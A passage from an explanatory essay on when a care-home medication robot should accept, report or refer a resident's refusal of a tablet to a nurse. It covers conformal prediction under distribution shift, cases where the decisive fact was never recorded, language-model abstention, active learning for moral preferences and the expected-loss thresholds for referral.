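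Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. Suppose the set misses the right verdict for 8% of lucid residents' refusals and 48% of confused residents'. If 5% of refusals come from confused residents, the overall error rate is 10%, as guaranteed. On a ward where half of refusals come from confused residents, it is 28%. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which uses the method to help robots detect unfamiliar situations, acknowledges that its guarantee applies only to familiar data. The guarantee limits how often the robot flags a familiar situation by mistake, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one.

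### When nobody recorded the decisive fact

Suppose Mrs Hall's daughter thinks the painkiller is making her mother dull and has told her to refuse it. The robot records mild harm, one missed dose, no confusion and a reason, encoded as (1, 1, 0, 1). The training set has 12 refusals with the same features, all labelled "accept". A nurse who knew about the daughter's pressure would report this refusal.

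All the methods above calculate their answers from the recorded features. If two cases have identical features, x = x′, any such calculation f gives f(x) = f(x′), so none of these methods can refer one case and settle the other. Here the classifier's confidence is high, the distance to the nearest training case is zero, and every classifier that fits the data gives the same answer. The conformal set would contain only "accept", and its guarantee could still hold, because it allows for some errors and such pressure may be rare. A better network could have told the dogs from the cats because they looked different in the pictures, but no network can recover a fact that is missing from its input.

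Detecting such a case requires information from another source. The robot could always ask the resident whether anyone has advised them not to take the tablet, though a resident under pressure might not answer freely. Relying on a language model to detect missing information is riskier. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions that lacked an adequate basis for an answer. When the researchers removed the patient's details from medical questions, the leading models almost never abstained. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained in 46% and 43% of the cases where they should have, compared with 66% and 71% for the models they were built from. The reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. Instructions describing when to abstain helped.

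Nurses can also visit a random sample of the residents whose refusals the robot accepted confidently, since its records would not show a fact like the daughter's pressure. If one in 100 of these cases involves such a fact, 50 visits have a 39% chance of including at least one, and 300 visits have a 95% chance.

Once a nurse finds Mrs Hall's case, which contradicts the 12 earlier ones, the designers can add a feature for pressure, as GenEth prompts an ethicist to do. They may not be able to fill it in for the old cases, because nobody recorded at the time who had spoken to those residents.

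### Choosing which cases to label next

Nurses return referred cases with verdicts, which can become training examples. Active learning selects the cases whose labels should improve the classifier most, usually those near its decision boundary or those on which plausible classifiers disagree. For MedEthEx, the best case to ask about would be the patient who refuses a cream that would prevent a mild rash. If the ethicist answered "try again", the same verdict would follow for the case with severe harm, so that one label would settle every case in the domain.

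Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested active learning on simulated people choosing between pairs of cases. It often learned their preferences faster than random selection did, including when they wavered over close calls. It did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, when people changed their values drastically and the cases had many features. It also lost its advantage when the learner's model of how a person decides differed greatly from how the person actually decided, which could happen if the person relied on different features.

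That last result matters for Mrs Hall because active learning would not select a thirteenth refusal with the features (1, 1, 0, 1) for labelling. The designers should therefore keep labelling some randomly chosen cases.

### The cost of referring too much

A nurse's time is limited, and a long queue of easy cases can delay the few that need her. Waiting can also do harm. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests AI agents on scenarios such as a chemical spill, where both acting and waiting for a person have potential consequences. In the care home, a referral may also require a lucid resident who has already said no to explain herself again.

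Designers can calculate when the robot should refer a case. Let p be the probability that a refusal needs reporting, and suppose, using the values in Yadav's main example, that wrongly accepting a refusal carries a loss of 5, a needless report 1 and a referral 0.5. The expected losses are 5p for accepting, 1 − p for reporting and 0.5 for referring. Referral has the lowest expected loss when p is between 10% and 50%. The robot should therefore refer a refusal that is 80% likely to be acceptable, but report one that is 55% likely to need reporting. If the loss from a referral were above about 0.83, perhaps at night with one nurse on duty, the robot should never refer.

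With these penalties, the signal that best detected disagreement in Yadav's study was hardly better than random at choosing which comments to refer. The model's confidence did much better, but partly by luck. Its scores were inflated, so a score of 50%, where the model is least confident, corresponded to about 24% of people finding a comment toxic. That happens to be close to the 17% at which an automatic decision has the highest expected penalty. Recalibrating the scores or changing the penalties could remove that advantage.

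The formula also treats Mrs Cole's case as having a 50% chance of error, although the nurses know all the facts and still disagree. At that probability, reporting and referring have the same expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to involve a nurse. The home might still want a person to decide, because Mrs Cole can question a nurse's reasons and ask her to reconsider.
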